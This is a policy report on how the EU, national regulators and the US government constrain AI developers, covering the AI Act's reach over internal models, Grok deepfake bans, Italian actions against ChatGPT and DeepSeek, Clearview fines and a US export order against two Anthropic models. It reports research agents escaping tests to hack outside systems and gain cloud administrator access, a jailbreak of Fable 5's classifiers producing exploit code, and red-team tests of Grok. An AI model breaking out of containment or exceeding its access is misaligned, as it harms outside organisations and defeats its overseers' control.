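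4. The model therefore carries the Act's duties, although no customer can buy it.

Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that a company's internal use of a model can itself count as placing it on the market. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, and office work at a software company is arguably a commercial activity. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines include some use in internal processes among their examples of placing a model on the market. Pistillo is less confident in this argument because it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

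One obstacle is that Recital 97 also exempts internal use that is not essential to a service for others and does not affect people's rights. The law firm Weil therefore tells clients that internal use is generally outside the Act. Much depends on what "essential" means. A model that checks a developer's expense claims is probably not essential to ChatGPT, but one that writes the training code for the next version may well be. An agent that breaks into a company and reads its customers' data also affects people's rights, but it would be odd for a law meant to prevent accidents to apply only after one had happened.

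Another exemption covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. Since the Act does not define such research, Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from work to develop a product. By analogy, a model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour would be exempt, but one that helps to improve the company's training methods would not. Pistillo admits that scale is an uncertain guide, because some pure science, such as the particle collider at CERN, is enormous.

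Pistillo reads the exclusion for testing, on which Küsters relies, as ending once a developer puts a system to use, even if only its own staff can use it. The answer in the Hugging Face case would then depend on whether OpenAI had been using the research model before July or only testing it, and the label "internal-only research model" fits either. If employees already relied on it for everyday work, OpenAI had arguably put it into service, but if they had only run tests on it, Küsters is probably right.

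The definition also requires own use "in the Union", and Pistillo finds it unclear how regulators and courts will interpret those words. A developer could try to stay outside the Act by blocking the system for employees in its European offices. That might not be enough, because the Act also applies when a system's output is used in the Union. The company would then have to keep the system's research results from those employees too, which would be awkward if its researchers in several countries work on the same products.

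Lawyers have not agreed on an answer. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. An incident involving only unreleased models would be harder to bring under the Act than one involving a company's flagship model. The argument for covering internal use is strongest for a system that European employees use every day, and much weaker for a model that has never left a test environment in the United States. Several of the 2026 incidents started in such environments.

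### What the AI Office has done

Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was in talks with the two companies by 31 July. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect two days later. They let the AI Office ask a provider to restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it, but the evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to Stan.

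The office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers on 24 August. It asked how companies protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to be ready.

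The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These could matter more for internal models than for products, because a company's employees may be the only people who know that an internal model exists or what it has done. A duty to report incidents achieves little if the provider has not noticed them, and OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the agents on the German wiki.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to people, property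 or the environment. Neither deadline clearly fits the wiki, where the agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage. The Commission has tried to make reporting less daunting by publishing a template in November 2025 and, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. Soares writes that Brussels has acknowledged the missing report and that the Act required one. If the Commission keeps to that view, it must read the Act as covering at least some accidents during testing. Punishing the omission would be difficult, however. The duty to report has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not issue fines until August 2026, so OpenAI could object to a fine for failing to report in May 2026. The Commission could reply that the breach continues until the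 company reports.

Even so, the EU obtained a report from OpenAI that American law may not have required. Arnold and Llerena examined the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it is doubtful that the Hugging Face incident meets every part of that test. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki takeover. The European duty has a lower threshold, so in this case the EU may have had a stronger claim to information from OpenAI than American states had.

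Turning that information into changes inside a laboratory is harder. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and it was still unclear whether the Act covered escaped test models. By early December the Commission had announced no fine or recall over the incidents. A decision against either company would probably end up in court, where judges would have to decide what "placing on the market" means.

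Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can tell the regulator it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses another. Research models are easy to replace, so an order against one may be out of date when it arrives. Pandit proposes that regulators check whether companies keep their commitments under the code of practice. Regulators would also spell out what companies might have to do after an incident, such as cut off their models' internet access until they have solved the safety problem. Such a rule would apply to how a company runs its tests, whichever model it is testing.

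Küsters asks, more modestly, that the Commission clarify how companies should report accidents from pre-release tests, whether in the code, in guidance or through a separate mechanism. That would at least remove the current incentive to treat every unreleased model as exempt, although guidance cannot extend the Act beyond what the Court of Justice will accept.

The Commission has publicly denied that it needs new safeguards. When journalists asked in September about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development of frontier models, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist but wants more money, expertise and political support for the AI Office. More staff would help to detect violations but would not settle the legal dispute.

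### The wait for Mythos 5

A developer can also release a model to a few chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access three months after the selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). European officials had already seen how much such access depended on the developer. In May, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access to a model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, the American broadcaster KFGO reported.

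Some of the delay may have had little to do with Anthropic's preferences, since in June the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign access to the same model. Washington could also limit access in future. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the Trump administration had not published its framework for AI models, and that it was unclear whether the framework ruled out sharing models with foreign governments.

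ENISA wanted to be among the first users of Anthropic's model, so that it could find weaknesses in European hospitals or power grids before an attacker did. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model to check that its provider follows the rules, but it does not entitle a cybersecurity agency to early access. For that, the EU needed Anthropic's consent, and probably Washington's.

Market access power rests on the threat of exclusion, which works on companies that want to sell as widely as possible. Anthropic had chosen not to sell Mythos 5 widely, and barring the model from Europe would only have prolonged ENISA's wait. Britain, whose market is smaller than the EU's, has relied on a government institute that developers allow to test their models. Market size therefore seems a poor guide to who gets early access to a restricted model. Technical expertise and good relations with the developer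 and its government can count for more.

One case cannot establish how often this will happen. Anthropic may have started with a small group for security reasons, and a model released to even a few customers in Europe is probably on the market under the Act. But developers have more reason to limit the release of a model with more dangerous abilities, so the EU may have the least commercial influence over the models it is most worried about.

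### Revenue from other models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell other models in Europe, so they have revenue to lose even if a particular model stays in the laboratory. The maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, including sales unrelated to the offending model. This fits with OpenAI's decision to file its report on the wiki even though nobody had publicly settled whether the Act covered the agents involved. A company with no European business would have had much less reason to file.

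But a fine still requires a breach of the law, and so far the power to restrict or recall models has applied to those on the EU market. If the Act does not cover an internal model, the Commission cannot lawfully punish its owner by blocking a different model that follows the rules. The developer in the earlier example makes a profit of 100 in the EU and faces a maximum fine of 30. Suppose safer internal testing would cost it 10, and it estimates a one in four chance that the Commission would discover a violation and win in court.

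| What the Commission can do | Loss if it succeeds | Expected loss | Cost of safer testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine the developer and bar all its models from the EU | 130 | 32.5 | 10 |
| Fine the developer only | 30 | 7.5 | 10 |

The developer saves money by testing more safely in the first case and by taking the risk in the second. The second case is closer to the law on internal models, so the EU has less influence over a company's research than the size of the company's European business suggests. Bad publicity, lawsuits and the cost of the accident would add to the developer's losses, but those do not depend on the AI Act.

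The Commission could get more leverage from that revenue by starting from the models on sale. The Act requires developers to secure both a model with systemic risk and the infrastructure that holds it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud. If that part also held models sold in Europe, the Commission could ask why OpenAI had not protected them, without having to prove that the Act covers the agents themselves. A developer would then have to contain its research models to keep selling its products. Customers outside Europe would benefit too, as they do from other security measures.

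The AI Office can also learn something about a company's internal systems from the reports that the code of practice requires on its products. For each model with systemic risk, signatories must describe how they have used the model to develop other models and outline how they plan to improve it over the next six months, including any use of other AI models. Companies that have not signed the code, such as Meta, may reveal less.

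Neither approach would let the EU stop a research project that doesn't affect a company's products. Only a government with home jurisdiction could do that, which for these companies means the United States and its states. California's frontier AI law explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, a requirement the EU Act never states as plainly. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and fifteen states have told it to preserve its documents. American authorities might also benefit from what Brussels learns. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the Act lets the Commission and EU member states share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so a report filed in Europe could reach a government with the power to inspect the laboratory.

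## Grok, ChatGPT and DeepSeek: what a national ban achieves

A government can block a chatbot within days, even if its country has no frontier developer and a much smaller market than the EU. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Italy issued orders against ChatGPT in 2023 and against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. OpenAI negotiated with the Italian regulator, while DeepSeek's developer replied that European law did not apply to it.

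### Two weeks in January

Grok has its own website and app, but it also works inside X, Musk's social network. Users there could ask it to undress the person in a photo, and the altered picture appeared publicly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the images users made in late 2025 and early 2026 were child sexual abuse material.

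India was among the first governments to react. On 2 January its IT ministry ordered X to fully review Grok (LexisNexis, *IT Ministry orders X to ‘audit’ and cease morphed pictures of women*, 2026). Nine days later, government sources said X had admitted its mistake and blocked about 3,500 items (LexisNexis, *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws*, 2026). The European Commission told X on 8 January to preserve its internal documents about the chatbot. On 9 January X limited image generation to paying users. The first national block came the next day (Ang, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*, 2026).

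Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that regulators in both countries considered the existing controls too weak, and that Malaysia had already sent X and xAI notices demanding better ones. The Philippines later imposed a temporary block too. On 12 January Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X, and the British government promised to make it a crime for companies to supply tools for creating nude images without consent. California, where xAI had its headquarters, announced its own investigation on 14 January. X published new restrictions later that day.

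### What X changed, and where

In a statement quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, a restriction that applied to all users worldwide. X also said it would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", which it did not name. Companies usually geoblock by inferring a user's location from their internet address.

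The Record found the statement confusing because both restrictions concern pictures of people in bikinis. The most natural reading, given in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, is that the worldwide restriction covers altering existing photos and the local one covers generating new images.

The worldwide restriction had large gaps. The next morning, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images with a button on X and on Grok's website and app, as Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. X's statement may still have been literally true, because it mentioned only "the Grok account", which replies to people in public posts.

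Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then asked Grok to alter clothed photos of themselves and each other. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. On 27 and 28 January, Grok did so for 29 of 43 prompts. Grok's public account no longer produced such pictures in large numbers, but the chatbot still made them on request. The results do not separate British from American users, so they don't show whether the geoblock worked in Britain. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, which suggests that xAI could have stopped Grok from fulfilling them anywhere.

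### How the blocks ended

Internet providers in Indonesia and Malaysia stopped customers from looking up Grok's address, but from the start people could get around this with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* quotes a reply from the Grok account that described the Malaysian block as "pretty lightweight".

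Malaysia restored access on 23 January, two days after officials met representatives of X. The company had confirmed that the required safeguards were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Indonesia began to restore access on 1 February in return for a letter in which X promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and procedures for handling incidents, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. The ministry said it would keep checking and could block Grok again.

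Both governments got commitments from X within about three weeks. But the commitments were vague, at least as officials described them, and Reuters began its second round of tests only four days after Malaysia lifted its block. Since the reporters were in other countries, their results suggest that any fix X made for Malaysian users did not extend to everyone, but they don't prove that X misled Malaysia.

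### The investigations in Britain and Brussels

Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). But on 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act limits Ofcom's ability to investigate images created by standalone chatbots. Ofcom could therefore investigate whether X had kept the images from spreading, but not how xAI had built the tool that made them.

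The investigation did produce one change, though it had no direct connection to Grok. Ofcom found that accounts that had not proved their age could see some of the pornography behind X's age checks, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. In October Ofcom set aside the part of the case about children's access to pornography and concentrated on illegal content. It had not yet issued even a provisional decision.

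The Commission opened its formal investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed Grok's risks and sent the Commission a report on them before adding the chatbot's functions to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The investigation was still open in early December.

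An earlier case suggests how long the Grok investigation might take. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, partly over its blue checkmarks, after a two-year investigation. In July 2026 it approved X's compliance plan, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X is asking an EU court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. If the Grok investigation also takes two years, it will end in early 2028.

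### A Dutch order about the people in the pictures

Offlimits, a Dutch charity that combats online sexual abuse, got a binding order much sooner. It sued X and xAI in Amsterdam and won on 26 March, two weeks after the hearing. xAI's lawyers argued that strict safeguards had been in place since 20 January, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*, but the court was not convinced. Shortly before the trial, Offlimits had managed to make a video of digitally undressed people, DutchNews.nl (2026) reports.

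The court banned the companies from using Grok to digitally undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while it could still make illegal content. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. A company that ignored the order would reach that limit after 100 days.

The order is hard to satisfy with a geoblock, which restricts access by the user's location, because the order protects the person in the picture. Someone in Brazil can upload a photo of a woman from Utrecht. Offlimits (2026) argues that because Grok does not check where victims live, it is no longer allowed to offer the function anywhere. DutchNews.nl reads the ruling more narrowly, as covering images of people who live in the Netherlands only if those images have also spread there. Even on that reading, blocking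 users in the Netherlands would not be enough, because a picture made abroad can circulate there.

### Who can take credit for the changes

X introduced the limit to paying users before either Indonesia or Malaysia imposed its block, so the blocks cannot have caused it. The worldwide editing restriction came after the blocks, but also after India's order, the start of Ofcom's investigation, Britain's promise to create a new criminal offence and California's announcement. Nobody outside the company can say which of these mattered most, or whether X would have acted over the bad publicity alone. California's announcement stands out because the state had home jurisdiction over xAI, which Indonesia and Malaysia lacked.

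Some smaller results can be traced to one country's actions. X wrote its letter to Indonesia to get the block lifted, and it repaired its age checks because Ofcom had complained. The Dutch court imposed a legal duty, but it was not responsible for the safeguards xAI had already introduced. Changes within a country are generally easier to attribute to its regulators than worldwide changes, which usually follow pressure from several governments.

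### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's action against ChatGPT involved fewer authorities. On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, had not told people it was doing so, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off for Italian users. The Garante published a list of conditions in April, and the service returned on 28 April.

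OpenAI's changes applied to different groups of people:

| Change | Who received it |
|---|---|
| A setting to turn off chat history and keep new conversations out of training | Users worldwide |
| A form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, open to non-users too | People in Europe |
| A button to confirm that the user was an adult, or at least 13 with a parent's consent | Users in Italy |

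The worldwide setting appeared three days before the service returned to Italy, but Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said it came from months of work and not from the ban. Companies have reasons to deny that a regulator made them act, and the ban may still have affected the timing. The objection form is more clearly linked to the Garante, which had demanded a way for people to object. OpenAI could offer the form to Europeans alone because honouring an objection did not require a separate model for Europe.

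Italy was also applying a law that covers the whole EU. Two weeks after the order, European data-protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT, so OpenAI had reason to fear similar orders in other EU countries. A country of the same size outside the EU would probably have had less influence.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which would put that revenue below €1 million. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, so the four-week interruption in 2023 achieved more than the penalty did.

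### Italy and DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Garante asked two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it for training. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer wholly insufficient and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data at once.

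The DeepSeek app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores a day earlier, but people who had already installed it could still use it, and the website stayed reachable. The model was also open-weight, so the order could not stop people from running copies they had downloaded. The order made DeepSeek harder to find in Italy, but it did not lead to the kind of negotiation that had followed the ChatGPT order.

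The Garante had used the same law against OpenAI, so the difference probably lies in what the companies stood to lose. OpenAI was selling subscriptions in Europe and wanted business customers there. DeepSeek gave its chatbot away, had no European office and kept its data in China.

DeepSeek has cooperated with some foreign regulators. In February 2025 it suspended new downloads in South Korea after the privacy regulator raised concerns, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and appointed a local representative. Downloads resumed in April with a revised privacy policy. In January 2026 it also gave Italy's competition authority binding commitments to warn users more clearly that its answers could be false. A warning is a small concession, whereas the Garante had challenged the company's basic handling of data. Still, DeepSeek's claim to be outside European law may have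 been more an opening position than a settled policy.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photos of faces from the internet and sells a search tool to police forces and other government agencies. A client uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets matching photos with links to where they appeared. European authorities found that the company had collected photos of their residents' faces unlawfully.

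| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for failing to comply |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued violations |

The EU fines total €95.7 million, excluding the conditional Dutch amount. Clearview is not known to have paid any of them. It has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there, so the authorities have no local bank account to seize and no sales to stop. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

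Clearview did contest the British fine. A tribunal cancelled it in October 2023, reasoning that the company served foreign law-enforcement agencies, whose activities fall outside British data-protection law. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling. It held that selling to a foreign state does not give a private company that state's exemption, and that Clearview's database was related to monitoring people in Britain, which the law covers even when a company does it from abroad. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal.

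The ruling helps other regulators establish jurisdiction over foreign companies that collect data from the internet. But Britain would probably still need an American court to enforce the fine, and most American states' laws on recognising foreign judgments exclude fines and penalties.

Regulators have therefore looked for people they can reach. Sweden fined its police in 2021 for using Clearview's tool, and the Dutch authority said it was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could put the company's managers at legal risk if they travel to Europe. These measures may keep Clearview out of the European market, but they do not remove Europeans' faces from its database.

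Illinois achieved more with its biometric data law. To settle a lawsuit under that law, Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. Illinois has far fewer people than France or Italy, but an American court could enforce the settlement.

### Worldwide, local or no change

OpenAI and X both made their worldwide changes with a setting or filter that was easy to add, and both faced several governments at once. Each new ban reduces what a company can earn from a disputed feature and adds another exception to maintain, which makes a single worldwide version more attractive. A small country that acts early and gets others to join can therefore have more influence than it would from the size of its market alone.

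A company is more likely to limit a change to one country when the rule protects that country's users and the company can tell roughly where they are. Ofcom's job, for example, is to protect people in Britain, so X could in principle satisfy it without changing anything for Americans. A small country can demand more by protecting people whose location the company does not know, as the Dutch order did. That order also had a better chance of being enforced than the fines on Clearview, because X's European operator is an Irish company and EU courts generally enforce each other's judgments.

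A company with no local assets and little interest in local customers may not change its product in response to a ban. Pressure on app stores or clients then only limits use inside the country.

Indonesia can stop people in Jakarta from opening Grok, but it cannot stop someone abroad from using it to undress an Indonesian woman in a photo, if such images are legal where that person lives. X's geoblock on these images applies where local law bans them, so each new national ban should extend it. The AI Act's new ban on systems that make them gives X a reason to apply the block in all 27 EU member states. Stopping this use everywhere would take similar laws in all the remaining countries where people use Grok, or a US order covering users worldwide.

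## The US order that switched off two models worldwide, June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, concerned about hacking, forbade Anthropic to let foreigners use two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Within hours, the company had switched off both models for all its customers worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. The US could impose them because Anthropic is based in San Francisco and has to obey American officials wherever its customers live.

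### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block anything resembling help with a cyberattack. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

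Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around the classifiers. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

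Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. From then on, it needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign person access, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its other models online.

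Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with officials and trained a new classifier against the technique. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

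The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its advanced models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

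### Export law without a border

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and usually publishes a list of what needs a licence. It can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule.

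The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their agreement to send a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the departments had not carried out such a review in Anthropic's case (S&P Global, 2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power the department had never used, according to an expert quoted by Reuters. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this, but he imposed the requirement on foreigners of every nationality, not just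 those from the listed countries. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule that way.

The order could cover people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports", which applies to anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. If an American company shows controlled designs to a Chinese engineer in its Californian office, the law treats this as an export to China. The rule made the order awkward for Anthropic because some of the researchers best placed to fix the safeguards may have been foreigners. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that permanent controls of this kind would make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit abroad.

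### Does answering a prompt export anything?

A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on the server and only the answer leaves it. The order's legality therefore depends on what, if anything, that person has received, and lawyers have considered three possibilities.

| What might count as exported | Whom a control would cover | Main difficulty |
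|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can get at them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Answers that help someone build or use a controlled item, such as hacking software | Foreigners who obtain such answers | Lutnick restricted the models and named no type of answer |
| Use of the model over the internet | Every foreign user | BIS had long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

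Only the third would straightforwardly support what Lutnick did, and it has the weakest basis in earlier practice. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that companies have relied on to offer cloud software to foreigners without a licence, and all three were still on its website in June. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone to a technology is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling an answer from Fable 5 a release is "a considerable stretch".

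In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of American technology. Critics take the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have that power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

The government's best reply is probably that a rival may be getting the technology piece by piece through distillation, which means training its own model on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this argument because it has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distillation.

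The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answer a controlled release. The comparison works best for foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can still be an export. However, a user of Fable 5 abroad does not receive any code.

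Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might fit that definition. This would justify blocking dangerous answers more easily than blocking help with a spreadsheet. To defend a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's classifiers could not separate the two, a factual point on which the company and the government disagreed.

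One customer, the San Jose legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that some of the company's developers are Canadians working in Canada, who could not do their jobs without the model. Legion asked the court to strike down the order as beyond Commerce's powers. It also argued that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which Congress has shielded from controls under a separate law on economic emergencies.

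No ruling was publicly known by early December. Federal courts often dismiss challenges to an order that the government has already withdrawn, although a case can continue if the government might do the same thing again. If the court dismisses this case on that ground, the next company to receive such a letter will know no more about its legality than Anthropic did. Anthropic itself negotiated instead of suing over the order, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results by negotiating.

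### The government's case and its critics

Officials say Anthropic left them little choice. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a "cyber weapon" usable. In Rozenshtein's summary of this account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. An anonymous official told Politico that the administration used export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call from Amazon. He said the government had made its own assessment, citing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests models.

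Another argument, from caution, is that officials who suspect a dangerous export should stop it first and settle the technical questions afterwards. The export lawyer Loveless sets out this view in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026). Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so its classifiers were much of what kept the public from using a very capable hacking tool. On the afternoon of 12 June, nobody could be sure that the Amazon technique would unlock only minor abilities.

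Anthropic disputed the danger from the start. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that no safeguard in the industry can stop every such jailbreak, so the same standard would halt almost all new releases. It later gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Anthropic's much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

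The company had an obvious interest in that result, but many outsiders agreed with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, and the number later passed 100. People who defend computer systems routinely find flaws, explain them and check the repairs, so CEPA, a think tank, argued that the controls handicapped defenders without deterring attackers. The government has not published an evaluation that answers these points. Caution can justify a pause of a few days while experts examine a new jailbreak, but keeping Fable 5 off for two and a half weeks is harder to justify if weaker models already on sale to the public could do the same things.

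Others objected to the procedure, regardless of how great the danger was. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). They asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology, and whether it had tested rival models against the same standard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued a few days before the order that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against political favouritism.

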